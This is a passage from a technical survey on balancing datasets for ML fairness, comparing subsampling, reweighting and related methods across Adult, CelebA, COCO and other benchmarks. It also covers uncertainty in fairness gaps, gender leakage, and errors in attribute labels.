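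Lum and colleagues propose measuring the variance of the rates across groups, because its bias has a simple form. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the groups' rates, so subtracting an estimate of the latter removes the bias. For two groups, this means subtracting the gap's squared standard error from the squared gap. An observed true positive gap of 10 points in the equal-cell test of 512 people becomes √(100 − 37.5), or 7.9 points. In the random draw, the subtraction gives a negative number, so the corrected estimate is set to zero. Setting negative results to zero brings back a little of the upward bias.

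Confidence intervals need a second correction. A common way to calculate them is bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the test set with replacement and measures the gap in each. The original sample already contains random error, and the resampling adds more. Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both. In their simulations with 100 groups, they counted how often a 95% interval contained the true variance:

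| Groups' true performance | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0% | 0% | 99% or more |
| Unequal | 10–15% | 60–68% | 93–95% |

The correction changed the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on 70% of Adult and compared its true positive rates across race and age groups on the remaining 30%. American Indians made up 0.9% of this test set, and people over 85 made up 0.1%. The disparities by race and by age both seemed clearly greater than zero without the correction, but both intervals included zero with it. The smallest groups have too few high earners to show whether the model treats the groups equally.

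Later methods reduce the noise by using data from other groups. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, add a few imaginary people to a small group, with the same mix of correct and incorrect predictions as everyone outside it. Suppose a model identifies 9 of 18 high-earning women and 60% of high-earning men. Adding 20 imaginary people with the men's results, about six of them high earners, raises the women's estimated true positive rate from 50% to 52.5%.

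Briscoe and colleagues tested this by repeatedly cutting ten groups from two datasets down to between 5 and 150 people. The adjusted scores were closer on average to the full groups' scores for all 15 metrics they tried. But the method pulls each group's score towards the others, so it can hide part of a real gap in a fairness audit. In the example, the gap falls from 10 points to 7.5. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) instead uses a statistical model to share information among related subgroups, and reports much more accurate estimates for small ones.

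### Repeated draws

Two researchers who build an equal-cell version of Adult with different random seeds will get different test sets and scores for the same model. Across draws, the standard deviation for the hypothetical model is 1.06 points for the true positive gap and 0.87 points for the false positive gap.

Averaging the gap over several draws reduces the variance from subsampling but not the uncertainty in the full dataset. If V is the variance of the gap on the full data and D is the variance between draws, the average over R draws has variance V + D/R.

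| Number of equal-cell draws | Error, true positive gap | Error, false positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1.31 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1.27 | 0.30 |
| Full data | 1.26 | 0.29 |

Ten draws recover most of the precision that subsampling lost. But a hundred draws would include nearly everyone in Adult at least once, so repeated drawing doesn't help someone who can run the model on only 512 people. If the model has already run on everyone, reweighting gives the same result without random draws.

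All the draws contain the same 1,769 high-earning women, so they are not independent samples, and repeating them adds no new information about those women. Dividing the standard deviation of 1.06 points by the square root of 100 gives an error of 0.11 points for the true positive gap, but the real error is 1.27. Miller warns against a similar mistake, treating repeated answers to one question as separate questions.

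Averaging the absolute gaps from many draws keeps the upward bias of a single draw, so a perfectly fair model would still show an average false positive gap of about 0.73 points. Averaging the signed gaps first and then taking the absolute value reduces this to about 0.23 points.

Random variation can also decide whether a model passes a fairness check. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares a fixed limit of 10 percentage points on the selection-rate gap with a statistical test that accounts for group size. It uses 20 train-test splits of Adult and COMPAS, with a new model trained on each. For one small group in COMPAS, the gap exceeded the fixed limit in about half of the splits, but the statistical test never indicated unfairness. For one group in Adult, the results of both methods varied between splits.

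The statistical test can fail to detect a disadvantage because a group is too small. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model rejects 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members before the test could detect a disadvantage, even if the model rejects every member of the group.

Confidence intervals help identify the verdicts that might change. *Same Model, Different People* ran the same models with different numerical settings, such as lower precision, and checked whether they still met a limit of 0.05. In one comparison, the interval included the limit for 17 verdicts, and 6 of those changed. None of the other 43 verdicts changed.

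Researchers should choose the random seed before they see any results. Suppose the true positive gap on the full Adult table is 2 points. The smallest gap across 20 equal-cell draws would be close to zero on average, so someone who tried 20 seeds and reported only the best result could show almost no gap.

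## Training on the subsample, and the alternatives to discarding data

Reweighting wastes less information than subsampling, yet subsampling has sometimes produced much better models, even after discarding more than 95% of the training data.

### Why a large model can ignore weights

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight, usually 1 divided by its cell's share of the data. In Adult, the weight for a high-earning woman is about 13 times the weight for a low-earning man.

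Weights affect a small model because it can't fit every example, and they shift its errors from one cell to another. A model large enough to fit the whole training set has no training errors to shift. In logistic regression without regularization, if the features separate the two labels perfectly, training leads to exactly the same boundary with or without weights. That boundary is the max-margin classifier, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

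Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained models of increasing size on two image datasets with the cells reweighted. One was the blond-hair task in CelebA. In the other, Waterbirds, models had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where most waterbirds had water behind them and most landbirds had land. On CelebA, error in the worst cell was 25.6% for the smallest network and over 60% for networks that fit all the training data. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6% for the best small model and 42.4% for the best large one. Average error fell as model size increased.

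With subsampling, larger models did better in the worst cell too. Making the cells equal in size left only 3.4% of the CelebA training images, but a large network trained on them had a worst-cell error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best reweighted model, which used all the images, had a worst-cell error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend towards the solution that requires the least memorizing, where memorizing means fitting an example through quirks that don't help with new ones. In one of their simulations, a spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of 3,000 examples. This feature has almost no noise, while the real feature points to the wrong label about 16% of the time. The table shows roughly how many examples a model would have to memorize if it relied on one feature or the other.

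| Training data | Examples | Memorized when using the spurious feature | Memorized when using the real feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 3,000 | 300 | 480 |
| Equal cells | 600 | 300 | 95 |

On the full data, a model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorize fewer examples than one that relies on the real feature. Subsampling reverses this, but reweighting does not, because it leaves the number of examples to memorize unchanged. In the simulation, large models had a lower worst-cell error than small ones once the cells were equal in size.

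Sagawa and colleagues also proved a version of this for linear models, but their proof requires the spurious pattern to hold for at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples. They acknowledge that their account assumes the real feature is noisier than the spurious one. In other tasks, a model may rely on the spurious feature because it is simpler to compute.

A second explanation is that extreme examples, which are more common in larger samples, can shift the max-margin boundary. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) show this in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* Suppose a single feature follows a bell curve of the same width in two classes, one with 10,000 examples and one with 100. The most extreme example typically lies about 3.9 standard deviations from the average in the large class and 2.5 in the small one. Since the boundary runs halfway between the nearest examples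 of the two classes, it moves about 0.7 standard deviations towards the small class, and the model misclassifies more of that class. Cutting the large class to 100 examples removes this shift on average. If the feature is instead spread evenly over a fixed range in each class, the examples in both classes nearly reach the ends of their ranges, and discarding data makes no difference.

Both explanations apply to models that fit their training data perfectly. Strong regularization, which penalizes large parameters, can prevent a perfect fit. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, it greatly improved the large reweighted models, though the models' average error rose. Models trained on subsampled data did well at most levels of regularization. A logistic regression on Adult has far too few parameters to fit all 48,842 incomes perfectly, so reweighting the examples would still affect it.

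### Results after careful tuning

Later experiments found a much smaller difference between subsampling and reweighting. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of training settings for each method, ran each five times, and chose the best settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Their reweighting changes how often training draws an example, not how much its loss counts.

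Besides CelebA and Waterbirds, they used two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and contradictions are more common when words such as "never" appear. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, which are more common among comments that mention a group such as women or Muslims. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent and the average time for one pass through the training data. Group DRO keeps raising the weight of cells where the model currently does badly.

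| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 39 |
| Subsampling to equal classes | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | 19 |
| Subsampling to equal cells | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 5 |
| Reweighting to equal cells | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 33 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 39 |

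Subsampling to equal cells used only 5,548 of CelebA's 162,770 training images, yet on average it did as well as reweighting. The tuning probably explains why reweighting did so much better here than in the earlier experiments. In a small simulation by Idrissi and colleagues, a reweighted model first learned the real feature, but its performance in the worst cell declined as training continued. Stopping at the right moment avoids this decline but requires knowing when to stop.

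Subsampling to equal classes did worse on average than ordinary training. It discards data but leaves the dependence between the attribute and the label in place. Group DRO was clearly better on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because the negation words help with only a small proportion of the examples.

Attribute labels mattered most for choosing settings. When the researchers chose settings by average validation accuracy, which requires no attribute labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points for subsampling to equal cells and by 17.2 points for reweighting. They recommend trying subsampling first because it is fast, less sensitive to regularization and stable during long training.

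### Why the smallest group sets the limit

*Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2023) proves that in some settings no method can guarantee much better results than training on the subsample. In other settings, a better method might still learn more from the discarded examples.

In their first setting, each example has one feature between 0 and 1 and one of two labels. The training data contain many examples of one label and only n_min of the other, while the test data contain both equally. Each label's density can change only gradually along the feature but can otherwise have any shape, which is what "nonparametric" means here. A method's excess risk is how much its error rate exceeds that of the best possible classifier. The minimax excess risk is the lowest value that any method can guarantee for every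 distribution of this kind. It satisfies

1/(600 · n_min^(1/3)) ≤ minimax excess risk ≤ C/n_min^(1/3)

where C is a constant. The number of majority examples doesn't appear. To halve either bound, the smaller class has to grow eightfold.

The upper bound comes from a procedure that discards majority examples at random until the classes are equal in size, divides the feature's range into a number of intervals proportional to n_min^(1/3), and predicts the more common label in each interval. This bound matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, so subsampling is "minimax optimal".

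The best prediction at any point is the label with the higher density there. Unlimited majority examples would determine one of the two densities exactly, but only more minority examples can show whether the other density is higher or lower.

In the second setting, two groups have different features, but people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label whichever group they belong to. Here majority examples can help, depending on how much the groups' features overlap. If the overlap is τ, from 0 for none to 1 for identical groups, the lower bound depends on

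n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj · τ.

With 10,000 majority and 100 minority examples, this is 200 with no overlap, 299 with 1% overlap and 5,150 with 50% overlap. The proof that subsampling is optimal therefore holds only when the overlap is small compared with n_min/n_maj. Chatterji and colleagues consider a high overlap unlikely in real datasets. But in Adult, men and women have many of the same ages, occupations and levels of education, so the theorem gives little reason to discard men.

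Neither setting covers a label that depends on both the features and the protected attribute. The first has no attribute, and the second assumes that the attribute gives no further information about the label once the features are known. The result also concerns the worst case, so a method that exploits known structure in a particular dataset could do better. Finally, the result describes a simple interval rule, not neural networks trained on a subsample.

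The results of an experiment with neural networks matched the theory. Chatterji and colleagues started with 2,500 pictures of cats and 500 of dogs for training, and tested on equal numbers of each. Adding dog pictures raised accuracy by about 6 points, while adding cat pictures helped little or not at all and sometimes reduced accuracy.

### Separating the loss of data from the benefit of balance

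Subsampling removes the dependence between the attribute and the label, but it also shrinks the training set. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these effects in *When More is Less*, using chest X-rays from four hospital datasets. The attribute was the hospital, and the label was one of seven diagnoses, "any disease" or "no finding". They trained a model on data from one hospital, added data from a second, and measured the worst accuracy among the four combinations of hospital and label.

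In 47 of 108 tasks, adding training data from the second hospital reduced worst-group accuracy, even though the test set included patients from that hospital. Diseases were more common in some hospitals than others, so a model could predict disease partly by recognising where an X-ray came from. In 37 of the 47 tasks, accuracy rose in the cells where this shortcut gave the right answer and fell in the others.

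The researchers balanced each pair by discarding images, usually of people without the disease, from the hospital where the disease was rarer. This can discard many images, but keeping the largest independent subset is a poor choice when it removes the examples a model most needs. For example, one dataset has about 243,000 images, of which 6.82% show pneumonia, and another has 113,000, of which 1.31% do. Equalizing the rates by the researchers' method discards about 91,000 images from the second dataset. Cutting pneumonia cases from the first would discard only about 13,600 images, but these would be more than four-fifths of its pneumonia cases.

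In the 47 tasks where adding a second hospital's data had hurt performance, balancing improved on the unbalanced pair in 45. The balanced pair also beat training on a single hospital in only 33 of those 45. In the 61 tasks where adding a hospital had helped, balancing made the result worse in 26.

Compton and colleagues then repeated the experiment, keeping the training set the same size as the original hospital's. Worst-group accuracy fell in 16% of tasks, compared with 27% when the size varied. So lost data explains some of the failures but not all. Another possible reason is that balancing makes disease independent of hospital across the whole dataset, but not necessarily among X-rays that look alike.

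Balancing helped most when the hospitals' disease rates differed widely. The study did not test reweighting. It also used a score that did not take hospital into account to decide when to stop training. Given what Idrissi and colleagues found about validation, this may have put all the models at a disadvantage.

### Methods that keep every example

Oversampling repeats examples until every cell is as large as the largest. In Adult, each cell would have 22,732 rows, and each high-earning woman would appear about 13 times. This keeps all the data, but a large model can memorize the repeated examples. Reweighting avoids the copies, but when training uses small random batches, an occasional heavily weighted example can change the model abruptly. Drawing a new subsample for every pass eventually uses most of the data, though the rarest cell still appears in full each time.

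*Bias Mimicking* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2022) proposes using several overlapping subsamples, one for each label. The method relies on the fact that the label and the group are independent if every label has the same mix of groups.

1. Choose a label and keep all its examples.
2. Subsample every other label until its mix of groups matches that of the chosen label, keeping as many examples as possible.
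3. Repeat for each label. Every example then appears in at least one subsample.
4. Train one network with a separate yes-or-no output for each subsample. Each output learns to distinguish its chosen label from the rest.
5. Freeze the network's internal features and train a final classifier on them with the full dataset. This step is necessary because the separate outputs' scores are not directly comparable.

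On Adult, keeping all the high earners and matching the low earners to their ratio of men to women removes only low-earning women, as in the earlier design. Keeping all the low earners instead removes only high-earning men. Bias Mimicking uses both subsamples, so everyone appears in at least one of them.

The last step carries some risk because sex and the label are still dependent in the full dataset. If the frozen features reveal a person's sex, the final classifier can use it to predict the label.

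Qraitem and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In the first two, the model predicted sex from face photographs, with age or race as the attribute. The third task was predicting blond hair in CelebA, and the fourth was recognising objects when the pictures in each class were mostly in colour or mostly in grey. The table gives average accuracy in percent, first over all cells, weighted equally, and then over only the cells that the dependence makes rare.

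| Method | All cells | Rare cells |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.0 | 69.2 |
| Subsampling to equal cells | 87.1 | 82.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| Bias Mimicking | 88.2 | 87.0 |

Most of Bias Mimicking's advantage over plain subsampling came from the object pictures. With all cells counted equally, the two methods tied at 90.8% on faces with race as the attribute, and subsampling was slightly ahead on CelebA, at 91.1% against 90.8%. Oversampling did consistently worse than Bias Mimicking. Reweighting did well on faces and hair but fell more than 10 points behind in the rare cells of the object task.

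Using both subsamples usually helped. On faces with race as the attribute, each subsample alone gave about 88%, and the two together gave 90.8%. On CelebA, one of the subsamples did as well alone as both did together. Qraitem and colleagues considered only groups that don't overlap, and they note that the method needs attribute labels for all the training data and enough examples in every cell. M4 is better suited to many overlapping groups.

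### Selecting small training sets without attribute labels

Datasets often don't record the protected attribute. Researchers already select small subsets, called coresets, without it to reduce the computation needed for training. They usually score each example by its difficulty. One common score, EL2N, measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the correct label.

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested five scores and several selection rules on ten datasets with known spurious features. They measured the dependence between an attribute a and the label y by the largest value of P(a | y)/P(a) over all attribute values and labels. This maximum is 1 when the two are independent and 1.27 in Adult, where men make up 84.9% of high earners but 66.8% of all people in the dataset.

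Selecting the hardest examples by EL2N generally reduced the dependence, and selecting the easiest increased it. On one dataset of car pictures, the measure of dependence was 1.92 in a random 10% of the data, 1.54 in the hardest 10% and 2.0 in the easiest 10%. A model that relies on a spurious feature makes larger errors on examples that break the pattern, so they count as hard. Scores based on how unusual an image is to a pre-trained network had little relation to the spurious feature on realistic datasets, so selecting by them was less likely to change the dependence in either direction.

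Reducing the dependence between the protected attribute and the label did not always give a better model. The next table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, after training on 40% of the data. The "balanced" subsets are only as balanced as the number of examples in each cell allows.

| Dataset | Random | Balanced | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 83.3 | 74.6 | 30.2 |
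| MetaShift | 73.8 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 58.6 |
| CivilComments | 77.4 | 72.0 | 63.0 | 43.2 |
| CelebA | 58.9 | 71.1 | 38.3 | 79.0 |

On CelebA, training on the easiest examples worked best and training on the hardest worked worst. In very small subsets, choosing the hardest examples often failed on other datasets too, probably because many of them have wrong labels or are too unusual to teach a model much. When Dharmasiri and colleagues kept the number of examples per cell fixed and changed only how they chose them, the hardest examples within each cell gave lower worst-group accuracy than random ones. This result supports discarding at random within cells when the attribute is known.

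In very small subsets, the easiest examples often give a higher average accuracy than the hardest ones, which hides the near absence of examples that break the pattern. When the attribute is unknown, Dharmasiri and colleagues suggest favouring hard examples, but only if the subset is large enough to perform as well as a random one of the same size.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, argue that a single difficulty score can't work well here. Networks tend to learn simple features first, so the score mostly reflects whether an example fits the spurious pattern. A picture of an ordinary bird on an unusual background may get a higher difficulty score than a picture of an unusual bird.

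Their method gives each example one score for the spurious feature and one for the real feature. It first trains a network while repeatedly giving more weight to the examples the network already predicts well, which pushes it towards the spurious feature. It then freezes this network and trains a second one with the first one's predictions added to its output, so learning the same feature again would barely reduce the loss. The two scores are the example's average loss in the first and second stages, respectively.

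The method first selects examples that don't fit the spurious pattern. It fills any remaining places with examples that do fit it, choosing those whose real feature is easy, or examples with a range of difficulties if the subset is small. The table compares worst-group accuracy, in percent, on four image datasets where the spurious feature is a background or a colour.

| Training data | Needs attribute labels | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
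|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, classes reweighted | No | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Random 10% | No | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| Hardest 10% by EL2N | No | 88.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
| Balanced 10% | Yes | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |
| Two-score 10% | No | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

The two-score method matched or beat balanced subsets with a tenth of the data and no attribute labels. The differences on Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B are small, and the result for balanced subsets on coloured digits varied widely across the three runs.

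This success depends on a network learning the unwanted feature first. In Adult, education or marital status may predict income more easily than sex does. The first network could then separate people by those features, and sex and income might be as dependent in the selected subset as in the full dataset. Fazla and Hashemi don't need attribute labels to select the subset, but measuring worst-group accuracy requires them.

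### Choosing a method

These choices assume that balancing suits the task, which depends partly on the causal conditions that Schrouff and colleagues describe. Anyone who tries one of these methods should compare it with ordinary training, using worst-group accuracy on validation data that include the attribute.

- If the model is too small to fit every training example, reweight the full dataset. Logistic regression on Adult is such a case.
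- If the model can fit everything, try subsampling to equal cells first. Reweighting is a reasonable alternative if there is time to tune the regularization and the stopping point.
- Train on a random subset of the same size as the balanced one. If it does much worse than the full data, the loss of examples is a problem. Bias Mimicking or group DRO may then do better, as may collecting more examples for the rarest cell.
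- If only a few examples have attribute labels, save them for validation. Use a difficulty-based method to select from the rest, and keep the result only if it beats a random subset of the same size.

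## Checking what still reveals the attribute after balancing

Balancing makes the recorded attribute independent of the recorded label. Other features, recorded or not, can still reveal the attribute, which is why Alabdulmohsin and colleagues added proxies to M4. When Schrouff and colleagues balanced only the first of two confounders, their network relied on the second, a green cross. Some of the attribute labels may also be wrong.

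### Measuring what labels and predictions reveal

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) tested whether image-recognition models still reveal gender after training on balanced data. The study used photographs of people from two datasets. COCO labels the objects in each photograph, such as plates or skateboards, and imSitu labels one activity, such as cooking.

Their measure uses a second model, the attacker, which guesses a person's gender without seeing the photograph. Dataset leakage is the attacker's accuracy when it sees only the correct labels:

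λ_D = (1/|D|) Σ 1[f(Y_i) = g_i]

Here |D| is the number of photographs, f is the attacker, Y_i and g_i are the labels and gender for photograph i, and 1[·] equals 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The attackers train and test on equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Model leakage uses a new attacker that sees the recognition model's predictions Ŷ_i instead:

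λ_M(a) = (1/|D|) Σ 1[f(Ŷ_i) = g_i]

The symbol a stands for the model's performance, measured by its F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted labels that are correct.

A model that makes many mistakes passes on less of the information in the labels. For a fair comparison, Wang and colleagues randomly change the correct labels until their F1 score matches the model's, then measure dataset leakage again. They call the result λ_D(a) and define bias amplification as

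Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a).

For a model trained on all the COCO photographs, the attacker infers gender correctly 70.46% of the time from the model's predictions. It is right 60.53% of the time from the correct labels after random errors are added to match the error in those predictions. The difference, 9.93 points, is the amplification. A better attacker might find more, so the measured leakage is a lower bound, but changing the attacker's size or training data changed the 70.46% figure by at most about 2 points.

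### What balancing did to leakage

To balance the data, Wang and colleagues capped the ratio of men to women for every label y:

1/α < #(men, y) / #(women, y) < α

With α = 2, for example, neither gender can appear more than twice as often as the other with any label. This cap is easy to meet in imSitu, where each photograph has one label. In COCO, discarding a photograph to balance one object can unbalance another, so the researchers went through the objects repeatedly until all of them met the cap. They could not reach exact equality in COCO, where the strictest split has a cap of 1.08.

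| Dataset and cap | Photographs | Dataset leakage, λ_D | Model leakage, λ_M | λ_D at the model's F1 | Amplification | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, none | 22,826 | 67.72 | 70.46 | 60.53 | 9.93 | 53.75 |
| COCO, 3 | 17,474 | 62.00 | 67.78 | 57.50 | 10.28 | 52.60 |
| COCO, 2 | 15,473 | 56.77 | 64.45 | 54.72 | 9.73 | 51.95 |
| COCO, 1 | 6,156 | 53.15 | 63.22 | 52.85 | 10.37 | 42.89 |
| imSitu, none | 24,301 | 68.26 | 76.93 | 56.46 | 20.47 | 40.11 |
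| imSitu, 1 | 14,684 | 53.99 | 74.83 | 53.20 | 21.63 | 33.94 |

In the strictest splits, the correct labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the models' predictions still revealed it. Amplification stayed near 10 points on COCO and rose slightly on imSitu.

Wang and colleagues think the models relied on features that nobody had labelled. Suppose a dataset has as many pictures of men cooking as of women cooking, but children often appear in cooking scenes and nobody has labelled them. A model could learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across the whole dataset, the model will then predict cooking too often for women.

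### How far the smaller sample limits the comparison

The strictest COCO split discards 73% of the photographs, and the model trained on it is much worse at recognising objects. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found that amplification varies with the amount of training data and tends to be lower for very small and very large training sets. The loss of data could therefore have changed amplification by itself. A random subset of 6,156 photographs with the original dependence would have separated the effect of balancing from the effect of having less data, but Wang and colleagues did not report one.

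The other splits make lost data a less likely explanation. Capping the COCO ratio at 2 removed most of the dataset leakage above chance and lowered F1 by less than 2 points, but amplification barely changed. The strictest imSitu split kept 60% of the photographs, and amplification did not fall there either.

The random errors in the baseline matter more. A model's real mistakes are often close to the correct answer. Predicting frying instead of cooking, for example, may reveal as much about gender as the correct label would, while a random change destroys that information. Without the adjustment for errors, the difference between model and dataset leakage rises from 2.7 to 10.1 points on COCO and from 8.7 to 20.8 on imSitu. Whether amplification stayed level or grew therefore depends on the baseline.

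The attackers also received raw scores for the models' predictions but only yes-or-no values for the correct labels. If a model scores skis slightly higher when a man is wearing them, the attacker can use that difference even if the model recognises the skis in both cases. Some of the measured leakage may therefore never affect a decision.

Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, add that the measure can't show whether gender influences the predicted objects or the reverse. But they found that older measures, which count how often a gender and a label occur together, can be worse on balanced data because their amplification score is zero by construction.

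In one experiment, balancing COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, did not produce equal predictions for Black and white defendants. The balanced data had 874 people for each combination of race and reoffending, so the recorded reoffending rates were equal. A decision tree trained on age and four counts of earlier offences, but not race, still predicted reoffending for 34.5% of the white defendants and 45.8% of the Black defendants. This 11.3-point gap was larger than the 6.7-point gap for a tree trained on the unbalanced data, but each figure comes from a single tree, so the increase may not be reliable.

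### Where gender shows in photographs

In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) looked for visual cues that could cause such results. They hid different parts of the photographs and trained a new classifier each time to tell pictures of men from pictures of women. They report AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random picture of a woman a higher "female" score than a random picture of a man. A classifier that guesses at random would have an AUC of 50%.

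| What the classifier could use in COCO | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 93.4% |
| The background and the person's blacked-out outline | 79.6% |
| A list of which labelled objects are present | 75.4% |
| The person's outline alone | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| The size and position of that rectangle alone | 58.0% |
| The photograph's average colour alone | 58.0% |

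The average colour is just three numbers, for red, green and blue. It probably reveals the gender label because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up. People labelled female fill 18% of the picture on average, compared with 13% for people labelled male.

Making the numbers of men and women equal hardly changed these results. With the person covered, AUC fell from 70.7% to 69.4%. We would expect this because AUC compares a random woman with a random man, and discarding men at random doesn't change what a typical man's photograph looks like.

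Removing the cues is difficult too. Wang and colleagues used adversarial training, in which a second network tries to predict gender from the model's internal features and training penalises the model when that network succeeds. On the full COCO data, this reduced amplification from 9.93 points to 4.57 and lowered F1 by only 1.2 points. Meister and colleagues examined a version that edits the photographs themselves and found that 76.8% of the pixels it removed were in the background. Some of those pixels may show the objects that a model is supposed to recognise.

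Meister and colleagues recommend deciding which cues are acceptable for a particular use and reporting results separately for each group. They don't claim that every cue is harmful or that a model trained for another task will use it.

### Repainting people instead of discarding photographs

Even when objects are fully labelled, combinations of them can reveal gender. In imSitu, unloading and indoor scenes are each more common with men, but unloading indoors is more common with women, who often appear with laundry or dishes. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) also found in *Men Also Do Laundry* that methods for reducing bias in single attributes can increase bias in combinations of attributes.

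Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) argue in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* that resampling can't solve this. A researcher can balance a combination of objects, such as a dog, a pizza and a couch, only with enough photographs of it with each gender. Balancing an unlabelled feature would first require knowing which photographs contain it.

As an alternative, they cover the person in each photograph and use an image generator to fill the space with a man in one image and a woman in another. Each background, whatever it contains, then appears equally often with men and women. Because image generators introduce stereotypes of their own, the researchers make 30 versions for each gender and select one that matches the description and preserves the original objects and colours.

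The table shows their results for one network on COCO. Mean average precision measures how well the network recognises objects. The ratio compares how often it predicts each gender when the person is covered, so 1 is ideal. Leakage is how much more the predictions reveal about gender than the correct labels do.

| Training data | Mean average precision | Gender ratio | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
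| Original | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Oversampled | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| Subsampled | 58.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Original plus repainted | 66.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Repainted only | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

Subsampling improved the gender ratio but hardly reduced leakage, and it reduced accuracy the most. Training only on repainted photographs did better on all three measures, although some leakage remained. Adversarial training had the lowest leakage, at 3.3, with a precision of 63.3.

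Training on a mix of original and repainted photographs appears to have led the network to associate traces of repainting with women. Most of the original people were men, so most of the people added by repainting were women. When the researchers repainted a random body part in each test photograph, this network's ratio of "man" to "woman" predictions fell from 3.7 to 1.5. The ratio barely changed for the network trained only on repainted photographs.

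A table has no simple equivalent. Changing "male" to "female" in a row of Adult would leave a woman recorded as a husband.

### Errors in the attribute labels

Suppose that Adult's sex column is correct, but a researcher has only a copy in which a random 5% of the entries are wrong.

| Recorded cell | People recorded | Share whose recorded sex is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Men, high | 9,511 | 99.1% |
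| Men, low | 22,317 | 96.8% |
| Women, high | 2,176 | 77.2% |
| Women, low | 14,838 | 92.3% |

The errors distort the smallest cell, high-earning women, the most. They add about 496 men to only 1,681 women, so nearly a quarter of the people in that cell are men.

Equal cells built from this copy contain 2,176 people each, and the recorded base rate is 50% for both sexes. But the true base rates are 53.9% for men and 45.0% for women, so the gap has shrunk from 19.5 points to about 9. Counting the recorded cells will not reveal this remaining gap, which would be 2.1 points if 1% of entries were wrong and 14.8 points if 10% were.

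Part of the 9-point gap comes from the higher base rate, because the same odds ratio produces a larger difference when the base rate is near 50%. Reweighting the copy to balance it at its original shares would reduce the gap to 5.6 points.

The same errors make a test less sensitive. If a model identifies 60% of high-earning men and 50% of high-earning women, the gap between the recorded groups will be only about 7.6 points.

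A researcher who knows the error rate e can correct for it, provided that errors are equally likely for everyone. If r is the recorded share of women among people with a given label in the full data, the true share is (r − e)/(1 − 2e). Among the high earners, this is (18.6% − 5%)/90%, or 15.1%, which matches the original table. The researcher can then choose recorded counts that balance the true ones. For example, keeping 2,176 recorded women and 1,367 recorded men among the high earners, and 1,772 of each among the low earners, would give both income classes the same true share of women, although the recorded table would look unbalanced.

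The effect can differ if the error rate depends on the label. If the 5% error rate applied only to high earners, the remaining gap would be 11.1 points. If it applied only to low earners, women's base rate would be 2.2 points above men's.

### Perceived and self-reported attributes

Errors of this kind are likely when people don't report the attribute themselves. For COCO, Meister and colleagues inferred gender from captions. They used a photograph if at least two of its five captions contained words such as "man" or "girl", and excluded it if the captions contained both male and female words. The inferred labels matched those of human annotators 85.4% of the time. If every mismatch were a random error, the same error rate in Adult would leave a gap of 18.8 points between equal cells.

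Meister and colleagues conclude that the noise doesn't significantly affect their results. That is reasonable for their purpose, since random errors would usually make gender harder to predict. Balancing is more vulnerable to this noise. For example, a caption writer who can't see a skier's face may write "man" because of the skis, and balancing skis against recorded gender would then leave too few women among the skiers.

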